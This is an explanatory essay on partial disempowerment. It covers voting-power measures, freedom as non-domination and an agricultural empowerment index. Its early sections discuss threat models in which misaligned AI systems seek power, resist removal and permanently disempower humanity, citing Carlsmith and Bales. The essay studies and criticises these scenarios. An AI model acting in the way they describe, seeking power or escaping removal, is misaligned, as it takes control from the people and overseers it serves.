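# Partial Disempowerment: How Much Control People Keep When Institutions and Machines Share Decisions

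## What disempowerment means and why it is often treated as all or nothing

Disempowerment is a loss of control, where control means how much the choices of a person or group affect what happens. It can happen to one person, a group or, in the case that most alarms some AI researchers, all of humanity. Control comes in degrees, so disempowerment can be partial. Only some people may lose control, or people may lose it over only some matters. Writers on the long-term future have nonetheless mostly treated disempowerment as something that either happens to humanity or does not.

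A woman claiming housing benefit fills in a form and attaches the documents she thinks the agency wants. A statute sets the income ceiling and the grounds for refusal. A program scores her file by comparing it with old ones, and every file above a certain score goes to a caseworker for closer checks. The caseworker has ten minutes, notices that a payslip is missing, and refuses the claim. It is not obvious who controlled the result.

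The claimant had a little control over the outcome. She would probably have got the money if she had attached the payslip, though she had no way of knowing that this was the choice that counted. The caseworker could have telephoned her. The legislators who wrote the grounds for refusal may have left office years ago, and none of them had her in mind, but a different clause would have produced a different letter. If the program's cut-off had been slightly higher, her file would never have reached a desk. It is easier to ask how much would have changed if any one of these choices had gone the other way than to name a single controller.

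Much of the decision-making in this example happens in non-human systems, meaning states, markets, companies or machines that settle decisions no single person settles, whether or not people work inside them. The benefits agency, including its caseworkers, is one such system, and the scoring program is another. Writers on AI risk often draw the line elsewhere. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human because, he argues, they remain "constrained by human abilities, and guided by human values" in ways that a fully automated corporation would not. That distinction suits his purpose of isolating a danger from machines, but it is less useful for understanding what happened to the claimant's control, since an agency can take that control away with or without a computer.

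Whether someone has lost control also depends on the baseline, the earlier or imagined state of control against which the present one is measured. If, twenty years ago, a single official who disliked single mothers decided such claims alone, the claimant may have gained control when the statute and the program arrived, because her own answers now count for more. The same refusal can still involve a loss of control compared with a hearing at which she could explain the missing payslip.

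### How the word came to mean losing everything

Carlsmith's report makes a six-step argument about the period up to 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and collectively cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth step, the one that matters here, is that this power-seeking scales up to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". Sixth, this would be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically cuts the value of the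 futures civilisation could realistically reach.

The fifth step requires that the loss of power be permanent and reach nearly everyone. Carlsmith notes that this could happen without a single AI system ruling the world, just as chimpanzees are powerless next to humans even though no one person governs the world. He is concerned only with unintended loss. People might one day knowingly decide to share power with AI systems, and he allows that this could be the right path.

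There is a good reason for setting the bar so high. Carlsmith wants to put a probability on each step, and a probability needs a proposition that comes out true or false. But the format hides something in his own figures. In 2021 he gave the first four steps 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each conditional on those before it, and gave the fifth 40%. Multiplied out, that makes about a 5% chance that power-seeking by AI systems disempowers nearly everyone for good, and about an 8% chance that it does its trillion dollars of damage and then falls short. The second number is the larger, and nothing in the argument's conclusion depends on what those worlds are like. In some of them people presumably shut the systems down and recover fully. In others they might not. (Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of catastrophe in 2022 from about 5% to more than 10%. He calls all these figures unstable.)

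Carlsmith considers the middle ground once. People might be unable to remove a misaligned system, or unwilling to accept the consequences of removing it, and might end up sharing power with it. He finds these scenarios strange to imagine and leaves them largely unanalysed, but he gives a reason to doubt that they would last. A system with long-term goals that has already grabbed power once, and got away with it, has every incentive to grab more. If that is right, partial disempowerment is a stage on the way to full disempowerment, and an analyst loses little by skipping it.

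The all-or-nothing reasoning has some force against a determined adversary. It is much weaker as a general claim about losing control, because it assumes long-term goals, which a statute or a scoring program doesn't have. The claimant's position may get worse or better over the years, but the program isn't designed to eventually leave her with no control at all. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues have since described a gradual loss of control that needs no such adversary. According to a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many social systems each move away from human influence in this process.

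The strong version of the claim also requires much more proof than a claim about partial loss would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation and restates its fifth step as "the full disempowerment of humanity". The paper points out that one must show more than that power would be useful to an artificial agent. One must also show that the agent would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to get it.

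### The survey question

The other source of the all-or-nothing habit is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group, gives to people who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which included three variants of a question about disempowerment. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another named the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the third added a limit of one hundred years.

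AI Impacts deliberately asked about extinction and disempowerment together. An earlier item in the questionnaire had offered an outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and it wanted to know how much of the probability respondents gave that outcome was for extinction or something equally bad, and how much was for lesser disasters. The word "similarly" limits the question to disempowerment that is about as permanent and severe as extinction.

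In 2023, the 1,321 answers to the general variant had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same variant. For the three variants together, the mean was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers; 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, has the same headline figures. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 while the mean, as here, moves by about two points. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to responded, and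 it thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

We can learn little about disempowerment from these percentages alone. A respondent who answers 10% may have put nearly all of it on extinction, or nearly all of it on a world where people survive without power. Someone who is almost certain that people will lose much of their say over the economy, but keep some or be able to win it back, ought to give a low number. Readers also shorten the phrase, leaving out disempowerment. Even in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the table of these estimates has a heading about the probability that AI "causes human extinction".

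Other answers in the latest round suggest that the researchers also worry about smaller losses. According to Portfolio, 77% saw large-scale manipulation of public opinion as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and around 70% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. Manipulation and authoritarian control both take control from people, though not necessarily all of it or forever. The joined question covers them only if they reach the scale of extinction.

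Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing on different grounds, citing critics who believe speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already does to privacy, labour rights and victims of discrimination. A reader can reject this complaint about emphasis and still find the question too coarse.

Surveys have kept using this wording anyway. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for an audience at Harvard. The audience was largely self-selected, and its mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, and its title shortens the combined outcome to "existential risk".

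### Three kinds of disempowerment

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, offers a finer vocabulary. It begins with two senses of power that political theorists have long distinguished: power-over, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise would not do, and power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses something, but both parties can gain power-to. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer and grows rich on it can do more than before, and so can her patients.

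Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. This is power-to, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. So even if AI systems gain power in this sense, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. Bales thinks further premises could support that conclusion, for instance that machines will acquire resources people need, but this requires claims about the machines' goals and how they pursue them.

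He then distinguishes three ways people can lose power. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power-over. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life: to get food and shelter, form relationships, and do things that seem worth doing. Disenfranchisement, which Bales defines for humanity as a whole, is lacking influence over civilisation's course.

Bales uses an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show why the word "illegitimate" matters. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, because they do things they would not otherwise do. But they have consented, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. If we change the example so that the coach stops listening to the players about whether an injured player should play, the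 coach dominates the team, but only on that matter. If the coach also stops listening about training hours, and then about contracts, the domination grows, with no obvious point at which it begins to count as disempowerment.

Incapacitation and disenfranchisement also come in degrees. On Bales's account, people have more power-to when they can undertake a broader range of actions, and humanity is more disenfranchised when it has less influence. Someone may be able to afford food but not a home, or have friends but no prospect of useful work. A population may set its own taxes but have no say over the weapons its neighbours build.

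The three can also occur separately. The coach's players may have no vote on the rules of their league, which leaves them without influence over the sport (a scaled-down disenfranchisement), while they live well under a coach they trust. In Bales's own, much larger example, people keep control of most of the Earth, perhaps because their weapons make an attack on them too risky, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity flourishes but has no say in what happens on the largest scale. Some would deny that this is disempowerment, and Bales leaves the question partly open because he thinks the choice of word depends on how bad one judges the situation to be. Either way, the example describes shared power that could last a long time, a possibility Carlsmith doubted.

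A powerful party can incapacitate people without dominating them if it takes the land or materials they live on but gives no orders. Domination without incapacitation is more contentious. An AI system might, for example, grow wealthy and hire people at good wages for its own ends. On one view, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit, so these employees are dominated, however comfortable they are. On a looser view, they are not dominated if they in fact benefit. Bales prefers the stricter view, and says that the harm of domination must then be weighed against the good wages.

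The same scheme applies to the benefit claimant. If she loses the flat because of the refusal, she has suffered some incapacitation, even if the caseworker followed fair rules and she could appeal. If the agency had paid her, but could have refused on a whim with no appeal, she would have kept the flat and still been open to domination, at least on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that an unused power to interfere is enough. Bales concentrates on power that someone actually exercises. We can't tell from either result whether the claimant has any influence over the statute.

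Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong, assuming that AI systems will be vastly more capable than people, have long-term, large-scale goals, and pursue power without limit. However, he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Milder losses of control can follow from weaker assumptions, so doubts about the radical case do not automatically apply to them.

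### What a graded claim has to specify

If disempowerment comes in degrees, a claim that people are losing control is incomplete until we specify who is losing it, over what, compared with which baseline, and for how long.

In Carlsmith's fifth step and in the survey question, the people who lose control are the whole species or nearly all of it, which excludes the common cases where some people lose control and others gain it. Bales observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control, and an average over everyone would hide that difference. As for what people lose control over, the claimant may have lost control over her rent but kept it over her vote, her work and her children's schooling, and combining these into one figure requires a view of how much each counts.

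The survey question does not specify whether disempowerment is relative to the control people have today or to the control they would have had in a future without advanced AI. These two baselines could differ a good deal, because people today do not govern their climate or their economies especially well.

How long a loss of control lasts is separate from how large it is. A coup can take almost all of a people's political control for a week, and a treaty can take a small part of it for a century. The survey question counts only losses that are both severe and permanent, but a loss that looks temporary can become permanent. If the claimant wins her appeal after six weeks, her own loss ends. But if the agency has by then dismissed everyone who knew how to decide a claim without the program, there may be nobody left who could give control back to the next claimant.

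## How much control one person has over a decision

The benefit claimant would probably have got her money if she had attached the payslip. Suppose the agency approves 80% of files like hers with the payslip and 30% without it. Attaching it would have raised her chance of approval by 50 percentage points, which is a natural first measure of her control over the decision.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, made this idea precise. He started from power-over, in the same sense that Bales uses, and asked how much difference one party, A, makes to what another, B, does. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A doesn't act. The amount of A's power is then

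M = p₁ − p₂.

If the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting for a tax increase after the president appeals for one on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, M is the difference, 0.3. M is 0 when the act makes no difference, and 1 when it guarantees a response that would never have happened without it. M is negative when the act makes the response less likely. Dahl imagines that asking his son to stay at home and mow the lawn inevitably makes the boy go swimming.

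M measures the effect of a particular act, so one person can have a different M for each act. In another of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it, the chance doesn't change, so M is 0. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. Likewise, the claimant might have no effect by phoning the agency but a large effect by sending a payslip. M also doesn't depend on what people know or intend, so her M for sending the payslip is 0.5 whether or not she knows that it matters.

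### The senator who guesses right

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 senators by their influence over Senate votes on foreign policy and on taxes between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what each senator had done before each vote, but nobody had recorded this, so they used the senator's own vote as a stand-in.

Dahl recognized that a senator who takes no position, guesses which way the majority will go and votes with it would top his ranking, even though the Senate has power over him and he has none over the Senate. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Senator Hoey, who ranked close to the influential Senator George, could have earned his place just by copying George's votes, though Dahl had no evidence that he did. Studies of whose preferences government policy follows face the same problem.

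This is the most damaging objection to M as a working measure. Dahl replied that the data are at fault. If researchers could watch senators before the vote, they could count a chameleon as having done nothing. He admitted that such observations are rare even for the Senate, which works unusually openly, but he thought the definition was still useful as a standard for finding the errors in practical measures.

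The reply leaves a gap, because Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe a man in southern California who prays for rain only on mornings when his newspaper forecasts it. Rain is likely on the days he prays and unlikely on the others, so comparing frequencies gives a high M, even though he has no power over the weather. To judge his power correctly, we have to ask what would happen if he acted differently on the same morning, with everything up to that moment unchanged. Dahl limits his measure to relations between people and requires some connection between them, which excludes the praying man but not a senator who sits in the same chamber as the man he copies.

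### Casting the deciding vote

Voting suits this kind of test because the rules specify exactly what each choice does. Lionel Penrose developed a measure of voting power in 1946. According to *Voting in the European Union*, he had in mind a hypothetical distribution of votes in the UN General Assembly. John Banzhaf arrived at the same measure independently in 1965.

A voter is decisive in a division of the votes if changing that voter's vote alone would change the outcome. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines the Penrose-Banzhaf measure as the proportion of all logically possible divisions in which the voter is decisive. This equals the probability that the voter is decisive when everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. A dictator scores 1, and someone whose vote can never change the outcome scores 0.

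In a committee of five people who have one vote each and decide by simple majority, a member is decisive when the other four split two against two. Four people can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of those are even splits, so her decisiveness is 6/16, or 0.375. Dahl's measure gives the same figure if we compare voting for a motion with voting against it. The motion passes with probability 11/16 if she votes for it and 5/16 if she votes against, a difference of 6/16.

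Her success, the probability that she gets the outcome she wants, is higher than that. If she is decisive, she is certain to get it. If she isn't, the others have already settled the matter, and their decision matches her wishes half the time. With D for decisiveness and S for success,

S = D × 1 + (1 − D) × ½ = (1 + D)/2.

For the committee of five, the formula gives a success probability of 0.6875. Under this formula success and decisiveness always rise and fall together, which helps to explain why specialists in voting power paid so little attention to success for decades. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012) recount this history in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*. Kirsch (2017) reports in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* that the formula is true only under the Penrose-Banzhaf assumption that everyone votes independently and is equally likely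 to vote either way.

In a large electorate of n people deciding by simple majority, the same assumption makes decisiveness approximately

D ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For n = 5 this gives 0.357, already close to the exact figure. For a million voters it gives about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Because of the square root, multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides each person's decisiveness by only 10.

### Real elections are not coin tosses

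One chance in 1,250 is far too high for an electorate of a million. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. A vote is decisive if the voter's state is necessary for a win in the electoral college and the vote in that state is tied. They multiplied the probability that the state is necessary by the probability of a tie if it is, using forecasts based on state polls from the week before the election. On average, an American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

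If all two million voters in a state voted by coin toss, the approximation would put each voter's chance of breaking a tie at about 1 in 1,800. Even if the state had only a one in ten chance of deciding the presidency, each voter's chance of deciding it would be about 1 in 18,000, more than 500 times the estimate for the four best-placed states.

The coin-toss model is wrong because it predicts results too close to an even split. If two million people toss fair coins, the share of heads will almost always be within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Votes in real states differ from an even split by several points, in ways that pollsters can partly predict, because voters share circumstances, newspapers and opinions about the candidates.

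Kirsch analyses an alternative that allows for this. A level of support for the proposal is drawn at random, with everything from 0 to 100% equally likely, and each person then votes for it with that probability. This assumption underlies the Shapley-Shubik index, the other well-known measure of voting power. Decisiveness under simple majority is exactly 1/n, so a voter among a million has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Success, however, settles at about 0.75, no matter how many people vote. If 60% support a proposal, 60% get what they want, and averaging the winning side's share over all levels of support gives three quarters. A typical voter in a large electorate therefore gets her way much more than half the time but has almost no control over whether she does.

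Toby Ord proves in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that one vote's chance of deciding a single-level election can't be much lower than 1/n unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. If the peak is on the favourite's side, results become less likely as the underdog's winning margin grows, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result in which the underdog wins. There are about n/2 such results, so if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the probability of a tie is at least 0.1 ÷ (n/2), or 0.2/n.

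*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) argues that forecasting models can use ordinary election data to estimate the probability of a tie in a state's election, even if no such tie has ever happened, because ordinary results show how widely outcomes scatter around a forecast.

Defenders of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure can accept all this. They offer it as an *a priori* measure, which describes the influence the rules give each voter before anyone knows what the voters think. A constitution that gives one region's delegates no possible influence is defective whatever those delegates want, and the measure detects this. That seems a good reason to use it in designing voting rules, but it doesn't justify telling a voter in Wyoming that she has one chance in several thousand of choosing the president.

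### A machine takes over some of the votes

Coin tosses are still useful for seeing what a change in the rules does. In this example, a machine takes over some of the seats on the committee of five and casts all its votes the same way. For now, a single coin toss decides the machine's votes, and each remaining person tosses their own coin.

With one vote, the machine has the same control as any other member. The four remaining people each keep a decisiveness of 0.375, but the person it replaced has no control. With two votes, the machine is decisive unless all three remaining people agree, which happens three quarters of the time. Each of those people is decisive only when the other two both vote against the machine, which happens a quarter of the time. With three votes, the machine has a majority on its own.

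| Votes held by the machine | Decisiveness of each remaining person | Decisiveness of the machine | Success of each remaining person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | none | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The machine gains one vote at each step, but each remaining person loses no control at the first step, 0.125 at the second and 0.25 at the third. These losses depend on the machine casting all its votes the same way. Two machines with one vote each, decided by separate coin tosses, would have left everybody at 0.375. A party boss who could instruct two human members would have reduced the other members' control as much as the two-vote machine did.

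Ana is one of the two people left beside the three-vote machine. If the machine votes her way 90% of the time instead of tossing a coin, her success is 0.9 and her decisiveness is 0. She got her way less than 70% of the time when the committee had five people, so on results alone she is much better off.

Ana's loss of control is even easier to miss when the machine goes from two votes to three. If the machine had two votes and agreed with her 90% of the time, and two other people still tossed coins, her success would be 0.925 and her decisiveness 0.25. Giving the machine a third vote would lower her success only to 0.9, but her decisiveness would fall to zero.

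You could not tell this from the committee's minutes. If the machine agrees with Ana equally often whether she votes for or against, a motion passes 90% of the time when she votes for it and 10% of the time when she votes against it. With those frequencies, Dahl's formula gives an M of 0.8, which makes her look very powerful. The true figure is 0, which we get by holding the machine's vote fixed and changing only hers.

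### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguishes luck from decisiveness, and *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out his definitions. Luck is a person's chance of getting the result she wants if she makes no effort, and decisiveness is how much that chance rises if she does. Success is the sum of the two. Ana has a luck of 0.9 and a decisiveness of zero. For Barry, a person's power depends on how much opposition she could overcome, so she has more power if she would be decisive across a wider range of cases where other people's preferences are unfavourable to her. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

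This use of "luck" covers people who do nothing. Van den Brink and Steffen prefer to say "success" only when someone's action matches the outcome, and "satisfaction" when only their wish does. In their example of satisfaction, a sunbather wants to be rich and a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. The two notions coincide when everybody votes at the same time and as they wish, but they differ for the people whose seats the machine took, who no longer vote but can still be satisfied with what the committee decides.

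A person can be decisive more often than a colleague but successful less often. Ingham and Kolodny construct a committee of five in which one member usually stands alone against the other four. In the rest of the votes, she and two others outvote the last two. If this happens 40% of the time, she gets her way only in those votes, but her vote is decisive in all of them because the margin is three to two. Each of the two members she helps to outvote gets his way 60% of the time but is never decisive.

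A permanent minority is the hardest case for measuring control by decisiveness. Ingham and Kolodny imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. No single vote ever changes the result, so every voter has a decisiveness of 0. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that the white voters are still more powerful, not just luckier, because having others disposed to vote with you is itself a kind of power, "the power of numbers". He also argues that a vote for the winning side deserves some credit even when that side would have won without it. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) proposes a measure that counts these partial contributions, which the Penrose-Banzhaf measure leaves out.

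Partial credit alone doesn't distinguish the power of white voters from that of black voters. A black voter who switched sides would also join the winners, and would earn virtually the same credit as a white voter. To give the white voter more power, we would have to assume that if he had voted against white supremacy, most other white voters would have too, because whatever changed his mind would have changed theirs. Ingham and Kolodny reject this as the same error as crediting the praying man with the rain. They also describe a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody votes for it. If we may assume a different past, each worker had the power to help the union win, since in the world where she votes for it the boss presumably never made the threat.

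Their better answer is that the minority's complaint is about its power as a group, not the power of each voter. The white voters as a group decide every vote, while the black voters as a group decide none and are oppressed by the resulting laws. A score of zero for each individual is correct, but it doesn't measure who controls the outcome when people act together.

Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, says that some groups are "systematically lucky". Owners of capital, for example, get much of what they want because no government facing an election will risk damaging the economy. Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains nothing here and that the word makes a political arrangement sound like fate. They argue that owners constrain politicians just by going about their business, and the Scandinavian countries show that different political choices leave owners with different amounts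 of power.

Dowding distinguishes a powerful group from a merely lucky one by whether it can respond when its interests are challenged. The test works well for Ana, who could do nothing if the machine began to vote against her. But Lukes and Haglund are right that her 0.9 has a history, because somebody chose that machine and gave it three votes. If Ana helped choose it or could have it removed, she has some control over the committee beyond what the vote count measures.

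### Getting what one would have chosen

The machine could agree with Ana 90% of the time for two reasons. Its designers may happen to share her tastes, or it may track what she wants with 90% accuracy and change its vote when she changes her mind. Her own vote has no effect in either case. In the second case, though, her preference affects the outcome, since the motion passes with probability 0.9 if she wants it and 0.1 if she doesn't. An M of 0.8 correctly measures the effect of her preference there, but not in the first case, where the agreement is a coincidence.

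The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that this kind of influence matters for freedom. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) reconstructs his view. A person has direct liberty over a matter when her own choice settles it. She has indirect liberty when someone else makes the choice but the outcome follows what she would have chosen. Sen's example is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would refuse it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. The doctors control the decision, but she still has indirect liberty because they follow her wishes. Sen wrote in 1983 that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

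G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, objected that Sen counts people as free when their preferences happen to be satisfied. By that standard, Ana would be free under the machine whose designers share her tastes. Pettit doesn't defend Sen against the objection, but he revises the view to meet it. In his version, Ana is free only if she gets what she prefers because she prefers it, and would get the alternative if she came to prefer that instead.

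Without the second condition, a prisoner who can't leave could make himself free by learning to like prison. The condition also explains why Sen objects to standard consumer theory, under which a person suffers no real loss if every option is removed except the one they would have picked. Some measures of power built for AI research use a similar idea by averaging over many possible goals. Under this condition, a machine gives Ana no control if its decisions match her wishes only because she wants ordinary things. Her lack of control will show when she wants something unusual.

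Cohen also complained that Sen's concern with what people are able to achieve makes a good life sound like constant exertion. The complaint would be fair if control had to be direct, since few people want to decide everything that affects them. Pettit answers that people's preferences can determine what happens without their making choices all day. Ana has what he calls virtual control if she leaves the machine alone while it does what she wants, but would step in and change the arrangement if it stopped doing so. This makes delegation compatible with freedom, but only if stepping in would work.

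### Depending on someone else's goodwill

The best version of the machine accurately follows Ana's wishes, whatever they are, on every matter before the committee. Her success is 1, and her preference settles every vote. But the machine's owner set it up that way because he likes her, and he can change it overnight without giving a reason.

Pettit thinks she has still lost something. Her preference is decisive only as long as the owner allows it, so he calls her control favour-dependent. A kind master who always lets his servant do as she likes is still her master. Pettit links this to a republican political tradition in which freedom means non-domination: nobody holds such unchecked power over a person, whether or not they use it.

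Pettit's main argument resembles the one about the prisoner. Suppose a woman's masters constantly interfere with her because she says what she thinks. She then learns to flatter them, or to hide what she is doing, and they leave her alone. If only actual interference counted against freedom, she would have made herself free by abasing herself, which Pettit finds unacceptable.

A critic can answer that we don't need a separate idea of domination, because a forecast of Ana's future success would already include the danger. If there is a 1% chance that the owner will reset the machine this year, her prospects are 1% less secure. A master who would certainly never interfere takes nothing from her. Pettit can reply to the first point that Ana could cut the risk to 0.1% by never wanting anything the owner dislikes. Her forecast would improve, but it wouldn't include how much she had given up. His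 argument is weaker against the second point. If Ana doesn't flatter anyone, doesn't worry and would never have met with interference, we will think she has lost something only if we already accept that a person's standing towards others matters apart from its effects.

Another objection is that everyone depends on the goodwill of others to some extent. In the original committee of five, any three members could have combined to outvote the other two at every meeting. Pettit allows for this by treating independence from favour as a matter of degree, which depends on how hard it is for others to impose their will, and he leaves it to judgement where unfreedom begins. An owner who has to give a month's notice and defend the change before an appeals panel has less power over Ana than one who can reset the machine overnight, even if the machine casts the same votes under either owner.

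## How many people control how much

Ana is one person on one committee. To find out whether a village or a country is losing control, we have to add up control across many people and many matters, and an average doesn't show how that control is divided. If people on average control half of what affects them, everyone may control half, or half the people may control everything that affects them and the rest nothing.

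Economists who measure poverty face the same difficulty, because one person may lack only schooling while another lacks schooling, clean water and income. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) describes a method that combines how many people are poor with how many things each lacks. Alkire and Foster also interpret the method's main measure as a measure of unfreedom.

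One application of the method deals directly with control. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013) describe the index they built for Feed the Future, a US government programme on farming and food, and tested in 2011 in parts of Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda. Other researchers have proposed indicators for whole societies, but researchers have already conducted many interviews for this one. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which helped create the index, says 287 organisations in 72 countries had used some version of it by July 2026.

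### From answers to an index

The first step is to choose domains, the areas of life in which to measure control. The US development agency USAID chose five for this index: decisions about farm production, control of resources such as land and credit, control of income, leadership in the community, and use of time. Each domain has a fifth of the total weight, divided among its indicators. Income has one indicator, worth the whole fifth, while resources has three, worth a fifteenth each.

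As *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* points out, designing such a measure involves value judgements. The pilot questionnaire also covered family planning and protection from violence, but the index leaves them out because it is about agriculture. A woman could therefore have a perfect score and no say in how many children she has. (IFPRI has since presented an index for people in any livelihood, with 12 indicators in four domains.)

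Each indicator then needs an adequacy cut-off, the level at which a person has enough control. For income, a woman must have at least some input into decisions about the money from one activity she takes part in, or feel that she could make her own decisions about her job. A say over minor household spending isn't enough. For workload, she must have worked less than 10.5 hours in the previous 24. Only her side of the cut-off counts, so nobody has to decide whether input into "most decisions" is twice as much control as input into "very few".

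A person's inadequacy score is the total weight of the indicators on which she falls short. If a woman has no say over income (1/5), has no access to credit (1/15) and belongs to no group (1/10), her score is about 0.37.

Another cut-off determines who counts as disempowered. In the agriculture index, that is anyone who scores above 0.2. Anyone at or below 0.2 counts as empowered, and the method sets that score to zero, so any remaining shortfalls drop out of the total. The woman in the example is disempowered, but if she joined a group and gained access to credit, her score would fall to exactly 0.2 and she would count as empowered, even though she would still have no say over income.

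Finally, the method multiplies headcount by intensity. Headcount, H, is the share of people who are disempowered, and intensity, A, is the average score of those people. The disempowerment index is

M₀ = H × A.

In an example with ten people and five equally weighted domains, each with one indicator, four people lack adequate control in 2, 3, 3 and 4 domains respectively, and the other six lack it in one domain at most. The four count as disempowered, so the headcount is 0.4. They lack control in 12 of their 20 domains, so the intensity is 0.6 and the index is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

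Now suppose the same four people come to lack control in 4, 4, 5 and 5 domains. The headcount stays at 0.4, so it doesn't reflect the change, but the intensity rises to 0.9 and the index to 0.36. The table compares these cases with two others and shows how each would look if only people with a score above 0.4 counted as disempowered.

| Domains in which people lack control | Headcount | Intensity | Index | Index with a cut-off of 0.4 |
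|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people: 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Four people: 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Nine people: 2 each | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ten people: 1 each | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The index is 0.36 both when four people lack control over nearly everything and when nine people lack it in two domains each. In both cases, disempowered people lack control in 18 of the group's 50 domains. Two of the four people have no adequate control over any part of their lives, which many of us would think worse than anything that happened to the nine. But someone worried about a whole population losing its ability to resist might think the second case is worse. The index alone can't settle this, so there is good reason to publish headcount and intensity beside it.

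The last row is more of a problem for anyone who wants to detect a gradual loss. All ten people have lost control in one of the five domains, but the index is still zero. If each of them loses one more domain, it jumps to 0.4. Small losses spread evenly over a population don't affect the index until people cross the cut-off, when all their losses are counted at once.

A lower cut-off would reveal such losses sooner. Alkire and colleagues chose 0.2 after trying several values, because they wanted enough disempowered people at the start to leave room for measurable improvement, but not so many that the index would barely respond. That makes sense for judging an aid programme, but it doesn't show that 0.2 is the right threshold for an early warning.

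### What the interviews found

In the pilot in south-western Bangladesh, 61.0% of women and 59.8% of men were disempowered. The disempowered women lacked adequate control in 41.6% of the weighted indicators on average, compared with 33.7% for the men, so the index was 0.254 for women and 0.201 for men. Lack of control over income accounted for about a fifth of the women's disempowerment but less than 3% of the men's, while weak leadership in the community accounted for 31% of the women's and 44% of the men's.

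In the western highlands of Guatemala, 71.3% of women and 39.1% of men were counted as disempowered. These figures come from a few hundred households in selected areas. Alkire, Malapit and colleagues (2013), in *Instructional Guide on the Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, warn that figures from Feed the Future areas don't represent whole countries. They also recommend interviewing a household's main male and female decision-makers, usually a husband and wife, separately and in private.

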